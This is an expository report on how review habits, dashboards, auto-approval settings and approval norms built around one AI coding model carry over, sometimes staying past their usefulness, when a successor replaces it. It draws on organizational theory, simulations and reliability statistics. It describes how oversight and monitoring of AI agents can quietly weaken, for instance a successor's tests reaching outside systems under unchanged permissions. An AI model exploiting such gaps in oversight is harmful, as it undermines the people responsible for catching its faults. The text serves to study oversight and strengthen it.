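# Organizational habits that outlive the AI systems they were built around

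## What carries over when one AI model replaces another

Organizations that regularly use an AI model develop ways of checking its work. People learn which outputs to read closely, which numbers are early signs of trouble, and which requests they can grant without much thought. *Oversight* means all the ways people, or tools they run, notice and stop harmful or faulty behaviour by an AI system. People develop these checks around one particular model. The organization usually replaces that model within a year or two, but the replacement doesn't force anyone to revisit the checks.

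When an organization replaces an AI model in some role with another model or version, the old one is the *predecessor* and the new one is the *successor*. *Carry-over* means that people keep a habit they formed around the predecessor when they use the successor. Whether carry-over weakens oversight depends on how the two models differ, and the people doing the checking often don't know those differences on the day of the switch.

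### A team and its coding model

A hypothetical team of software developers maintains a clinic chain's appointment system. For a year, they have used one coding model as an agent. A developer gives it a task, and it edits files, runs commands and proposes a finished change. The software around the model, its *harness*, supplies instructions, tools, memory and limits. The harness requests a developer's permission before certain steps, and a developer reviews each finished change before it goes into the product.

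In the first weeks the developers read everything the model wrote. It often got time zones wrong, and its database code sometimes lost records, but its documentation was nearly always fine, and so were its tests, the small programs that check whether other code works. By the third month the developers were reading date and database code line by line and scrolling past the rest. That is a *review shortcut*, a learned way of checking only part of an output because the rest has usually been fine. It is a form of *automation complacency*, reduced checking of an automated system because it has seemed reliable. Real reviewers seem to change in the same way. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code in *Habituation at the Gate* and found that they approved more and commented less as they gained experience.

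The team also built a *dashboard*, a standing display of chosen measurements that raises an alert when one crosses a threshold. It shows the share of the model's changes that fail the automated tests, the number of changes the team has had to undo after release, and the number of errors clinic staff run into each hour. The developers picked these measurements because they had reflected the model's earlier failures. For example, when the model misinterpreted a task, many tests failed at once.

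Permissions took longer to settle. At first a developer had to approve every request to run the tests, read log files or download code libraries, dozens of times a day. None of these requests did any harm, so the team switched all three kinds to *auto-approve*, which lets an AI agent act without asking a person first, but still required a person to approve anything that touches the live database. The team also came to follow a rule that a change to documentation needs a thumbs-up from whoever is online, and someone later added it to the guide for new staff. The setting and the rule both reflect an *approval norm*, a shared understanding, written or not, of what may go ahead and how much checking it needs first.

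All of this seems reasonable on the team's part. Checking takes time, and a year's experience of where a model fails is a good reason to check those places first.

### Where the habits sit

Some of the team's habits are unwritten. Senior developers know that test files are safe to skim, and newcomers learn this by watching them. That makes skimming test files a *routine*, a repeated pattern of action shared by several people in an organization. Other habits are written down, such as the line about time zones in the review checklist and the documentation rule in the guide for new staff. Still others are settings, such as the permission list with its three auto-approved commands and the alert thresholds on the dashboard.

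What could end a habit depends on where it is kept. A developer who has problems because of a bad test will start reading tests again and will probably tell the others. A checklist changes only when someone edits it, but people do see it. A permission list stays in effect after everyone has forgotten the reason for it, and a developer who joins later never sees the requests it allows.

Replacing the model need not touch any of these places, since it can be as simple as editing the line of code that names the model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for changes that moved an application off a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. In about 93% of nearly 4,000 such changes, developers renamed the model in place and left the surrounding structure alone. Only 4.5% of the messages attached to a wider set of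 migrations mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, a set of tests that checks whether something that used to work has stopped working. About 11% of the changes added at least one line of testing code. Kim also estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the official shutdown date, when developers could usually no longer compare the new model side by side with the old one. These figures may understate how much testing teams did, since a public code change doesn't record tests run elsewhere. They also concern applications built on a model, and don't directly measure how people reviewed its output.

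### What a replacement can change

A successor can make errors more or less often than the old model, and it can make different ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model near retirement, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The company counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers because it preferred that response to a confident mistake. One candidate, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave more correct answers than the old model on both test sets. It said "I don't know" less often than the old model on the company's own questions (4.3% versus 11.7%) but more often on a public set (8% versus 5.5%).

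The test sets were small, so these percentages are rough. But if a team had tuned an alert on that rate to the old model, then after the switch the alert could stop going off for one kind of work and start going off for another, even though the new model was better at both. Verint eventually chose two other successors, one for requests that involve files and one for most other requests, so habits formed around a single model now had to work for two.

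Changes in a model's behavior can be harder to spot than changes in its accuracy. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide for companies, warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly, apply safety constraints more aggressively or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. In one example, an updated model interprets relative dates differently and passes wrong dates to a tool, and the problem shows up three weeks later as a drop in completed tasks. The guide adds that an update can also weaken a model's response to unsafe requests. This is practitioners' advice, not measurement, but it fits what Verint saw.

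Capability changes too. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that across six upgrades of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of coding ability. A more capable model can do more under a permission that nobody has edited. The clinic team auto-approves the command that runs the tests, and that command executes whatever the test files contain. The old model wrote short, simple tests. Its successor might write tests that start other programs and contact other systems, and these would run under the same approval.

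The organization decides what a model can access. Because a better model can take on bigger jobs, the team might connect the successor to the live logs or let it work outside its *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems. The team couldn't learn about the resulting risk from the developer's description of the new model, because the risk comes from the team's own decision.

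### How often models change

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compiles the retirement schedules of four AI developers up to November 2026. Across 141 dated versions of text models, the median time from release to shutdown was 16 months. The median was 18 months at OpenAI, 16 at Anthropic, 11 at Mistral and 10 at Google. The final retirement notice came a median of 11 months after release.

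Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists eight models with retirement dates in 2026. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and recommends a model from the GPT-6 generation as its replacement.

Organizations have to replace a model when it is retired, but they can switch sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period on a marketplace where buyers can switch models by changing one string of text. Hua counted eight upgrades in two Claude model families between February and September 2026. Companies with long contracts and validated systems probably move more slowly; Casey and colleagues estimate their own cycle at roughly twelve months. The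 clinic team's year with one model is ordinary for an organization that waits for the retirement notice, but long for one that adopts every release.

Both developers tell customers to test before they switch. Anthropic recommends testing the application thoroughly well before the date, and OpenAI suggests running typical requests through both models and comparing outputs, speed and cost. This is sensible advice for checking whether the product still works, but neither list of recommendations mentions the customer's own review practices or permission lists.

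### Sound carry-over and stale habits

A carried-over habit is sound if the facts that justified it still hold for the successor, and a *stale habit* otherwise. Whether a habit is stale depends on how the successor actually behaves, not on how carefully the team has thought about it.

Habits can go stale in two directions. They can become too lax, so that faults get through, or too strict, so that people spend effort on problems the successor no longer has. For the clinic team it might look like this:

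| Habit | Fact behind it | How it could become too lax | How it could become too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read date and database code, skim tests | The predecessor's faults were in date and database code | The successor writes tests that pass without checking anything | The successor handles dates correctly, and reviewers still study every line |
| Watch three numbers | Bad work failed tests or caused visible errors | The successor's faults pass the tests and corrupt records quietly | The successor runs unfinished work through the tests more often, so alerts go off over good changes |
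| Auto-approve three commands, sign off on all database work | The three commands did no harm; database work sometimes did | The successor's tests reach other systems | The successor's routine database work is reliable, and it waits hours for a signature |

A habit can become outdated even when the new model is better than the old one. Suppose the new model makes half as many mistakes, but some of them are now in the test files, which the developers only skim. More faults may then reach the clinics than before. A team is most likely to hear about a new model's average error rate, but that isn't enough to tell whether skimming the test files is still safe.

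Excess strictness also wastes people's time. If they spend an hour checking time zones that are now correct, they have less time for other work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a handbook on running such systems, treats human judgment as limited and so recommends using automated monitoring to direct people to the cases that need them.

How long a stale habit lasts is less clear. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that people build stable practices and expectations around a particular model, and that these may not transfer automatically to its replacement. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), the joint performance of people and a machine-learning system can fall substantially after an update, then recover as users revise their understanding of the system. The paper also raises the possibility that users defer to the new version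 because they assume newer means better. Recovery also requires people to notice the errors. Even after they revise their understanding, an alert threshold set for the old version stays the same until someone changes it.

### The missing direct study

A direct study would follow one organization through a replacement. For some months before and after the switch, a researcher would record how much of each change the same people opened, how long they spent checking it, what they approved, and whether anyone edited the permission list or the thresholds. The researcher would also need an independent count of each model's faults and where they were. Without it, there would be no way to tell whether unchanged checking still suited the new model or was out of date. Comparison with a similar team that kept the old model would help separate the effect of the switch from that of, say, a busy season.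 As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

Hua comes closest, comparing the same developers' pull requests (proposed code changes) on public GitHub in the week before and the week after they moved to a newer Claude model. The number of comments per pull request hardly changed, and the time until a change was accepted rose by a statistically insignificant 2.4%. Carry-over would produce this pattern. But the study was designed to measure productivity, and in a related sample 90% of pull requests had no approval from anyone except the author, so there was little review by a second person to carry over. The share of changes that failed automated checks also stayed about the same, so perhaps the developers had no reason to check differently.

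*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a single company. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% over a period that included three major model releases. The company's logs don't record which model a developer was using, so we can't tell whether the fall coincided with a change of model. The load on each reviewer also roughly doubled over the same period, which may be enough to explain the fall.

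Related research is also limited. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) finds limited evidence on how reviewers of AI-written changes reach decisions and set team rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work on their own for long periods.

That leaves several kinds of indirect evidence, which have to be weighed separately because each has different limits and they can't be combined into a single measurement. A theoretical model can show when an unchanged check ought to fail, but not whether real teams leave their checks unchanged. Researchers can deliberately swap the machine in an experiment, but usually only with volunteers and for a few hours. Accident reports and *postmortems*, organizations' written accounts of how a failure happened and what they will change, describe real institutions closely, but only those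 where something went wrong. Usage logs cover many ordinary days but seldom show how carefully anyone read.

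## What theory predicts about persistent routines and unchanged checks

Long before anyone had to review AI-written code, researchers were explaining why organizations keep routines after conditions change. Their theories concern factories, offices and space launches, so applying them to a change of AI model takes some argument. More recent work examines how people learn, or fail to learn, what an AI system gets wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how an unchanged check can let through more faults from a better model.

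### Routines as memory and as truce

Nelson and Winter (1982) argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that organizations mostly "remember by doing". A routine stays available because people keep performing it. Each person has to know their own job and recognize the signals that call for it, such as a half-built car arriving on the line or a reading on a gauge, but nobody has to be able to describe the whole procedure. Much of the knowledge involved is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it fully. Manuals, computer memory and equipment hold some of the rest.

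The clinic team's habit of skimming test files fits this description. It stores a year's experience with little effort. But skills that people use only briefly every year or two get rusty, and Nelson and Winter regard drills as a costly and inferior substitute for real practice. Developers who have skimmed tests for a year will be out of practice at reading them closely, which is a problem if the successor's tests need close reading.

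Nelson and Winter also treat the replacement of people and machines as normal. A routine lasts only if the organization keeps imposing it on new people and equipment, and managers put a lot of effort into keeping the work running as before. For a model switch, this predicts that a team will adjust the new model's instructions until its output fits the existing review, and will be slower to ask whether the review suits the new model. Kim's finding that developers nearly always rename the model in place and leave the surrounding structure alone is consistent with this, though a code change doesn't show what the developer was thinking.

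Routines also settle conflicts. People in an organization disagree about how much work is enough and who may check on whom, and a working routine serves as a truce on those questions. Proposing a sensible change can then look like starting a fight, so a change that seems obvious to an outsider may never happen. Suppose the clinic team's auto-approve setting ended a long quarrel between developers tired of interruptions and a security lead who wanted to see every request. Anyone who suggests turning it off for the new model reopens that quarrel. The habits that were hardest to agree on may therefore be the hardest to revisit, even when everybody knows the model has changed.

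This account fits some organizations better than others. Nelson and Winter had in mind large organizations whose top managers can't observe most of the details, and they say that research laboratories and consulting firms, whose main business is change, don't fit neatly. A bank with thousands of developers probably can't drop a habit as quickly as a few developers who talk every day.

### Competency traps

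In *Organizational Learning*, a review of research on how organizations turn experience into routines, Levitt and March (1988) observe that a routine preserves the lesson of an experience but not the experience itself, so people who weren't there can still follow it. A new developer at the clinic chain learns that a documentation change needs one thumbs-up. The guide for new staff doesn't include the fact that the rule was based on one model's record with documentation, so the developer can't tell that the rule might have expired with that model.

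They also describe the *competency trap*. People get better at whatever procedure they use, so good results with an inferior procedure lead them to use it more, and they never get enough practice with a better one for it to pay off. Suppose the best way to review the successor's work is to read its tests first and its database code second. The developers try this for a few days. It's slow because they are new to it, and they find few problems because they don't yet know what a bad test from this model looks like. They go back to the method they are good at, and nothing corrects their early impression of the alternative.

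Levitt and March say the trap is more likely when the new procedure is only somewhat better than the old one, since a much better alternative usually wins. The risk also rises when an organization chooses quickly between procedures, and falls when it quickly gets good at a new one. For oversight, this suggests that a successor system with glaring new faults may be less dangerous than one with subtle faults, because the benefit of a new way of checking is obvious at once when the faults are glaring.

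In *Revisiting the Competency Trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) show that even a rational learner who looks ahead and explores the optimal amount comes to prefer an option that starts well and gets worse with practice over one with the same expected value that starts badly and improves. Being more thoughtful or experimental therefore isn't enough for a team to escape the trap, and a team that sticks with its old checks isn't necessarily being careless.

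Levitt and March describe another problem, *superstitious learning*, in which people feel sure they have learned something but are wrong about the causes. When outcomes are nearly always good, people credit whatever routine they happen to follow. If the clinic team's model rarely fails, every month without a failure will seem to confirm the team's review shortcut, even if the shortcut catches nothing. Learning also suffers when a situation keeps changing before people understand it, because their adjustments tend to drift at random. An organization that adopts every new model might change its checks often and still never match them to any model's faults.

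### Normalization of deviance

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) retells the main argument of her 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, O-rings sealing the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan, a sociologist, wanted to know why NASA had kept flying for years when it knew flights were damaging the seals.

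Her answer was the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to accept what it first saw as a sign of danger. It happened in these steps:

1. Engineers inspected a returned booster and found O-ring damage that the design had not predicted. They treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They analyzed the damage and concluded that if the main O-ring failed, a second one would hold.
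3. They accepted the risk in an official review, and the shuttle flew again and came back safely.
4. That decision became a precedent. When more damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.
5. They went on to accept more and more risk. No single decision looked unusual, so they didn't notice how far they had moved.

The warnings were also hard to read at the time. Several clean flights might follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. In January 1985, after three very cold nights on the launch pad, engineers found the worst damage so far, but they thought such a cold spell was unlikely to happen again. By the middle of that year O-rings were eroding on every flight, and engineers took the regularity as proof that they understood the problem.

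Vaughan found that NASA managers had followed every launch rule before the Challenger accident, and that following the rules helped convince them that the shuttle was safe. Early accounts had blamed them for breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that senior reviewers depended on the engineers closest to the problem for information, so their reviews ratified the earlier judgments. NASA moved managers and changed its review rules after Challenger. Seventeen years later it lost the shuttle Columbia after a similar history of tolerated damage, this time from foam that hit the vehicle during launches.

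Something similar could happen with approval norms for an AI model. Suppose one of the predecessor's tests unexpectedly contacts an outside server. A developer investigates and finds it harmless, and the team accepts it. The team then judges the next surprising test against that one. After a year, nobody remarks on a test that contacts several outside systems. When the successor arrives, the team applies the same looser standard to it. This last step goes beyond what Vaughan studied, since NASA was flying the same type of shuttle throughout. NASA's engineers also had data on the hardware they were judging, whereas the clinic team has none on the successor.

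Normalization of deviance explains less about review shortcuts, because it starts with an anomaly that somebody notices, and a team that skims test files may never notice one. Both of Vaughan's NASA cases ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how often an organization accepts a known anomaly and turns out to be right. Shuttles routinely came back with some damage, and NASA couldn't have kept flying them without accepting some of it.

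### Routines that change in use

Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, object to the view that routines simply make organizations rigid. They separate a routine's *ostensive* aspect, the general idea people have of it, from its *performative* aspect, what particular people do at a particular time and place. For example, "Review each change before release" is ostensive. A developer who reads one change on a Tuesday afternoon and stops at a strange test is performing the routine, and may change how the team thinks of it. The research that grew out of this idea, which Feldman, Pentland, D'Adderio and Lazaric call *routine dynamics*, treats routines as a source of both stability and change.

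Flexible performance doesn't always lead to lasting change, though. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* draws on a researcher's time inside a high-tech manufacturing company, where a routine persisted even though people adapted it to the situation. It persisted partly because of what people intended when they carried it out and partly because of the organization around them.

The two views probably hold for different habits. Feldman and Pentland's view should hold where a person carries out the habit, is free to do it differently and finds out how it went. Skimming test files meets the first two conditions and sometimes the third. Nobody performs an auto-approve setting or an alert threshold, so the older view of memory as stored in equipment fits those better. The documentation rule falls in between, because the written rule stays the same but a wary developer can still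 read carefully before giving a thumbs-up.

Even when people change a routine, they may change it in the wrong direction. A developer in a hurry, for example, adapts the review by reading less. To fit their checks to a successor AI system, people have to find out where that system makes mistakes, and their ability to do so depends partly on the checks they already have.

### Learning only from what people check

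Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who work with an AI over 100 rounds. In each round, a person does a task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the answer, which takes extra effort. Each person keeps updating a belief about how often the AI is right, partly right or wrong. Someone who checks an answer learns how good it really was. Someone who accepts it unchecked gets a weaker, optimistically biased signal, so a poor answer can count as a better one. Biswas assumes this asymmetry, but it is plausible because a wrong answer that causes no immediate trouble looks just like a correct one if nobody checks it.

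On its own, the asymmetry made only a small difference: on a scale from 0 to 1, trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 when people observed it through checking and at 0.534 when they didn't. Social influence mattered far more. Biswas let people see colleagues accept answers unchecked and made that choice more attractive the more common it was. As this influence went from zero to its strongest setting, the rate of checking fell from 29% to 0.2%. Making checks easier raised the rate from only 4% to 12% in one set of runs, because it left the social influence in place. Checking declined gradually, which would make the change harder to notice in a real workplace.

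The AI's quality never changes during a run, so the simulation can't show what happens when an organization replaces a model. Biswas also did not fit it to data from real users. But the asymmetry implies that a habit of skimming tests will delay the discovery that skimming is no longer safe after a replacement. Suppose the clinic team's new model writes 200 test files a week, 5% of them check nothing, and developers open one file in fifty. They open four files a week and find a bad one about once every five weeks. By then, about 50 bad files have gone into the product. If they opened half the files, they would find about five bad ones in the first week.

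People learn about some faults without reading the code. If a bad change crashes the booking system, for example, clinic staff will complain. The asymmetry therefore matters most for faults that stay hidden for a long time, such as slowly corrupted records or tests that check nothing.

### Update opacity

Even when people notice that a new version behaves differently, they may not be able to tell why. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where an expert can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same details for a second patient, who is identical in every relevant way, and gets a different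 diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be worse, since adding training data sometimes makes a model less accurate. The doctor already had to weigh the system's judgment against their own, and now also has to weigh two versions of the system against each other.

Developers may get less warning than this doctor, because they may never see the kind of contradiction that made the doctor suspicious. They seldom give the same task to both models, and Kim estimates that most migrations happen after the old model's official shutdown date.

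Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the underlying problem is access to information over time. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. Sometimes the record exists, but it is in another department or deep in a technical document that the user has no time to read. And sometimes the user has the information but can't act on it because it is too technical or abstract. In each case, the user's understanding remains "anchored to an earlier system state". The cause can be a new model, but it can also be a change to an interface, a data source or other software that alters the outputs or what they mean to the user.

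Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring several properties of a system and alerting users when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on it, even if the system still meets its overall requirements. Reporting every change would give users too much to read, while reporting none would let their understanding go out of date. Stopping updates would leave the system less and less suited to changing conditions. But the importance of a change depends on how people check the output. A decline in the quality of tests is a nuisance for a team that reads every test but a serious problem for one that skims them. The company that develops the model usually doesn't know how carefully a team checks.

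### How a better model can let more faults through

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose the clinic chain's software group has grown to handle 10,000 changes a month, and its reviewers check them the same way before and after a switch of models. The old model gets 4% of changes wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. The new model gets only 2% wrong, but its errors look different, and reviewers catch 30% of them.

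| Per month (illustration) | Predecessor | Successor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 400 | 200 | 50% fewer |
| Caught in review | 320 | 60 | 81% fewer |
| Escaped into the product | 80 | 140 | 75% more |

If the group's dashboard shows defects caught in review, that number falls by 81% while the number of escaped defects rises by 75%. Managers would probably be pleased, since a better model would also reduce the number caught. An alert for high counts would not go off.

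The number of caught defects is the number of changes multiplied by the error rate and the catch rate, and the dashboard doesn't show the last two separately. If the managers assume that reviewers still catch 80% of errors, they will infer from 60 caught defects that 75 changes were wrong and 15 errors escaped, when 140 actually did.

A small audit might not help. If someone picks 50 of the month's changes at random and reads them the way the reviewers do, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.8)⁵⁰, or about 80%, with the predecessor and 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.3)⁵⁰, or about 26%, with the successor. An audit of the successor's changes will therefore probably find nothing, and the group could easily take that as good news. An auditor who recognized every fault would have a 64% chance of finding one. To have a 95% chance, the group would need to audit about 500 changes if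 it read them as it usually does, or about 150 if it recognized every fault.

A large enough improvement in the model can make up for a stale check. The successor produces 200 wrong changes, so reviewers would have to catch 120 of them, or 60%, to keep escapes at the old level of 80. If the error rate falls by some factor, the share of errors that reviewers miss can rise by the same factor before more faults escape. Here the error rate halves, so the missed share can double from 20% to 40%. If the successor got fewer than 0.8% of changes wrong, fewer faults would escape than before even if reviewers caught none of them.

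Reviewers can also learn. Suppose their catch rate starts at 30% and rises by ten percentage points a month until it is back at 80%. The number of faults that escape each month returns to its old level in the fourth month, after 120 extra faults have escaped. From the fifth month fewer escape than with the predecessor, and by the end of the eighth month the total since the switch is also lower than it would have been with the predecessor. But if the group switches again after three months to another model with unfamiliar errors, it will have let through the 120 extra faults without reaching the months when fewer escape.

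These totals treat all faults as equally serious, although 140 misspelled labels would do less harm than 80 lost patient records. The example also can't show whether catch rates fall this far in practice. Testing that would take experiments with real reviewers.

### How much the predecessor's record should count

The clinic team also has to decide how far its experience with the old model applies to the successor. Suppose it checked 500 of the old model's documentation changes and found no errors. What error rate should it expect from the successor?

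Statisticians face a similar question when they want to use data from an old clinical trial in a new one. One of their tools is the *power prior*, which *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* credits to Ibrahim and Chen. A prior describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing new data. A power prior uses the old data to inform that belief, with a weight, *a*, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (counted in full). According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, a weight in between works like including only that fraction of the old patients.

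The calculation for the clinic team starts with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the true error rate is *θ*, the probability of 500 clean outputs in a row is (1 − *θ*)⁵⁰⁰. The power prior raises this probability to the power *a*. The expected error rate is then 1/(2 + 500*a*). *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* discounts old results in the same way, by adding a fraction of the old successes and failures to a uniform prior.

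| Weight *a* | What it assumes | Expected error rate (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 500 outputs might as well have come from the successor | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | They are worth 50 outputs from the successor | 1.9% |
| 0 | They reveal nothing about the successor | 50% |

The 50% is the midpoint of the uniform prior, not a forecast, and a team with any other information about the successor would start from a more sensible figure. The middle row is more useful because a team would also arrive at its 1.9% if it ignored the old record completely and found no faults in 50 of the successor's documentation changes. A team considering a weight of 0.1 can therefore ask whether its old record is as informative about the new model as 50 careful checks of that model would be.

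A team that carries over a review shortcut without thinking about it acts as if *a* were 1. The record may also be weaker than it looks. If developers had properly read only 50 of those 500 changes and skimmed the rest, 1.9% would have been a fairer estimate for the predecessor itself.

Statisticians don't agree on how to choose the weight. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* describes the weight as the expected agreement between old and new data, and warns that it can be hard to elicit. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of the method is that the weight is difficult to choose.

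Safety engineers have a related idea, the *proven-in-use argument*, which uses a product's service history to support its use in a new setting. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation that systems at the two most demanding safety levels have a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Few AI models could meet the two-year condition, since the median text model is shut down 16 months after release. Schäbe and Braband also note that a simple statistical model for evaluating software reliability, in an annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508, was controversial and under revision.

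*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) is more skeptical, warning that old data often represent a new system poorly because the design, use and surroundings have all changed. It recommends having experts estimate the effect of these changes, and adds that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the old data.

An old system's record is a safe lower limit on its successor's reliability only if the successor is certain to be no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate the effect of doubt. Suppose an assessor knows that the old system fails with probability *p* and has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 1 − *c*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.2%, that rate is 0.2% with full confidence, 1.2% with 99% confidence,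 and 10.2% with 90% confidence. It rises so sharply because, in the worst case, a new system that is worse than the old one fails every time. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how a little doubt about the change can matter more than a long record.

Littlewood and colleagues found that using the old system's record as the prior for a new system gives predictions that are too optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even if the new system is known to be better. Suppose, for example, that the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail every time. The new one is perfect if the old one was, and otherwise fails once in every hundred uses, so it is certainly no worse. Now it passes 50 tests. Someone using the old system's prior would conclude that the new system is perfect, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. But the improvement has made any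 remaining fault harder to detect. A system that fails once in a hundred uses passes 50 tests about 61% of the time, so there is still a 38% chance that the new system is faulty.

To justify a weight near 1 for documentation, the clinic team could give both models the same tasks, read all the results closely and see whether the faults are similar in number and kind. It should compare the models separately on documentation, tests and database code, since a new model can be better at one and worse at another. The old record would still help with faults too rare to appear in a comparison of that size. For more common faults, the team could rely on the old record much less because it would have enough evidence about the successor itself.

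## Experiments on inherited norms and on automation that changes

Whether more faults get through after a switch to a better model depends on how far reviewers' catch rate falls and how soon it recovers. Experiments can help answer this because a researcher can change the people, the task or the machine at a chosen moment and measure the effect. Older experiments studied groups that pass a habit on to newcomers, pairs who keep playing cards the way they first learned, and people supervising a machine that sometimes fails. In newer ones, researchers update an AI helper while people are working with it.

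### Habits that pass to newcomers

In a dark room, a still point of light seems to move. People can't measure the movement, so they rely on one another's estimates. In 1961 the psychologists Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion to create a false tradition. Collaborators posing as ordinary participants said the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people judging alone said about 4. The researchers then replaced the collaborators one at a time with newcomers, who heard the group's estimates and unwittingly passed them on to later newcomers.

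The exaggeration lasted for several rounds of replacement after the collaborators had left, but it shrank quickly. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, report that Jacobs and Campbell had expected their strongest conditions to produce a tradition that would last without weakening. Instead, estimates fell sharply toward the natural level in every version, partly because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they learned from. The number of collaborators made little clear difference.

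MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted estimate had been too implausible to last. It was far from 4 inches and allowed almost no variation, whereas people's own estimates spread over about 7 inches. They ran a similar experiment with groups of four male high school students. In each round, every member called out 30 estimates, and then a newcomer replaced one member. Some groups started with three collaborators, who left over the first three rounds. The collaborators gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches in some of these groups and 15 to 21 inches in others. Groups with no collaborators settled between 2 and 8 inches.

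| Round after the last collaborator left | Estimates still within 9–15 inches | Estimates still within 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, by the fourth of these rounds nobody in the group had ever sat with a collaborator. In the groups with the milder exaggeration, nearly three quarters of the estimates were still in the planted range. By the eighth round the averages had fallen to 7.3 and 6.5 inches, compared with 4.6 in the groups that never had collaborators. There were only two groups of each kind, and by then the differences between the three kinds were no longer statistically significant.

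So a habit can outlast everyone who saw it begin, and it lasts longer when it is only somewhat wrong. A newcomer to the clinic team who hears that test files are safe to skim has little reason to find this odd. But the newcomers in the dark room also watched the light 30 times a round and could form their own view. A developer who skims test files gets far fewer chances to do that, so the habit could take much longer to correct at work.

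The effort a habit takes also affects how long it lasts. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three men, without talking, each chose a number so that the three numbers added up to a target. The researchers gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and taught the same procedure to each newcomer. By the fourth generation, the groups given complicated procedures had switched to easier ones. The easy procedures lasted through all 11 generations, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

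If review habits behave the same way, the ones that save effort will last longest. The clinic team's rule that someone must approve all database work takes time every day, so people will look for reasons to relax it. Skimming tests saves time, and people have little reason to stop until something goes wrong. Habits that are too lax for the successor may therefore last longer than habits that are too strict.

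All of these experiments changed the people and kept the task the same, whereas the people usually stay when a model is replaced. *The Concept of a Routine* (Hodgson, 2004) retells an anecdote that is closer to model replacement. An expert studying film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War couldn't explain why they paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier recognized the pause as the time crews had once needed to hold the horses. The equipment had changed completely, but the crews had kept a step that no longer served a purpose. This is a single anecdote, and the habit took only a few seconds.

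### Pairs who kept their first strategy

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a cooperative card game to watch a routine form between them. The game uses six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, and the other four lie on the table, two of them face down. On each turn a player can pass or swap cards with the table, and the pair tries, without talking, to get the red 2 onto a target spot in as few moves as possible. One player may swap with the target only if the two cards match in color, and the other only if they match in number.

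Two strategies work well. Suppose the black 4 is on the target. The color player can put the black 2 there, and the number player then swaps in the red 2 to finish. Or the number player can put down the red 4, and the color player then swaps in the red 2. Each strategy is faster in 54 of the 120 starting deals that require this choice, and they tie in the other 12.

Cohen and Bacdayan found that pairs of players developed interlocking patterns of moves that had the main features of organizational routines. They argue that each player stores their part of the routine in procedural memory, the kind people use to ride a bicycle. Hodgson quotes their description of such knowledge as slow to decay, hard to put into words and hard to transfer to new circumstances. A habit stored this way would probably survive a change in the task.

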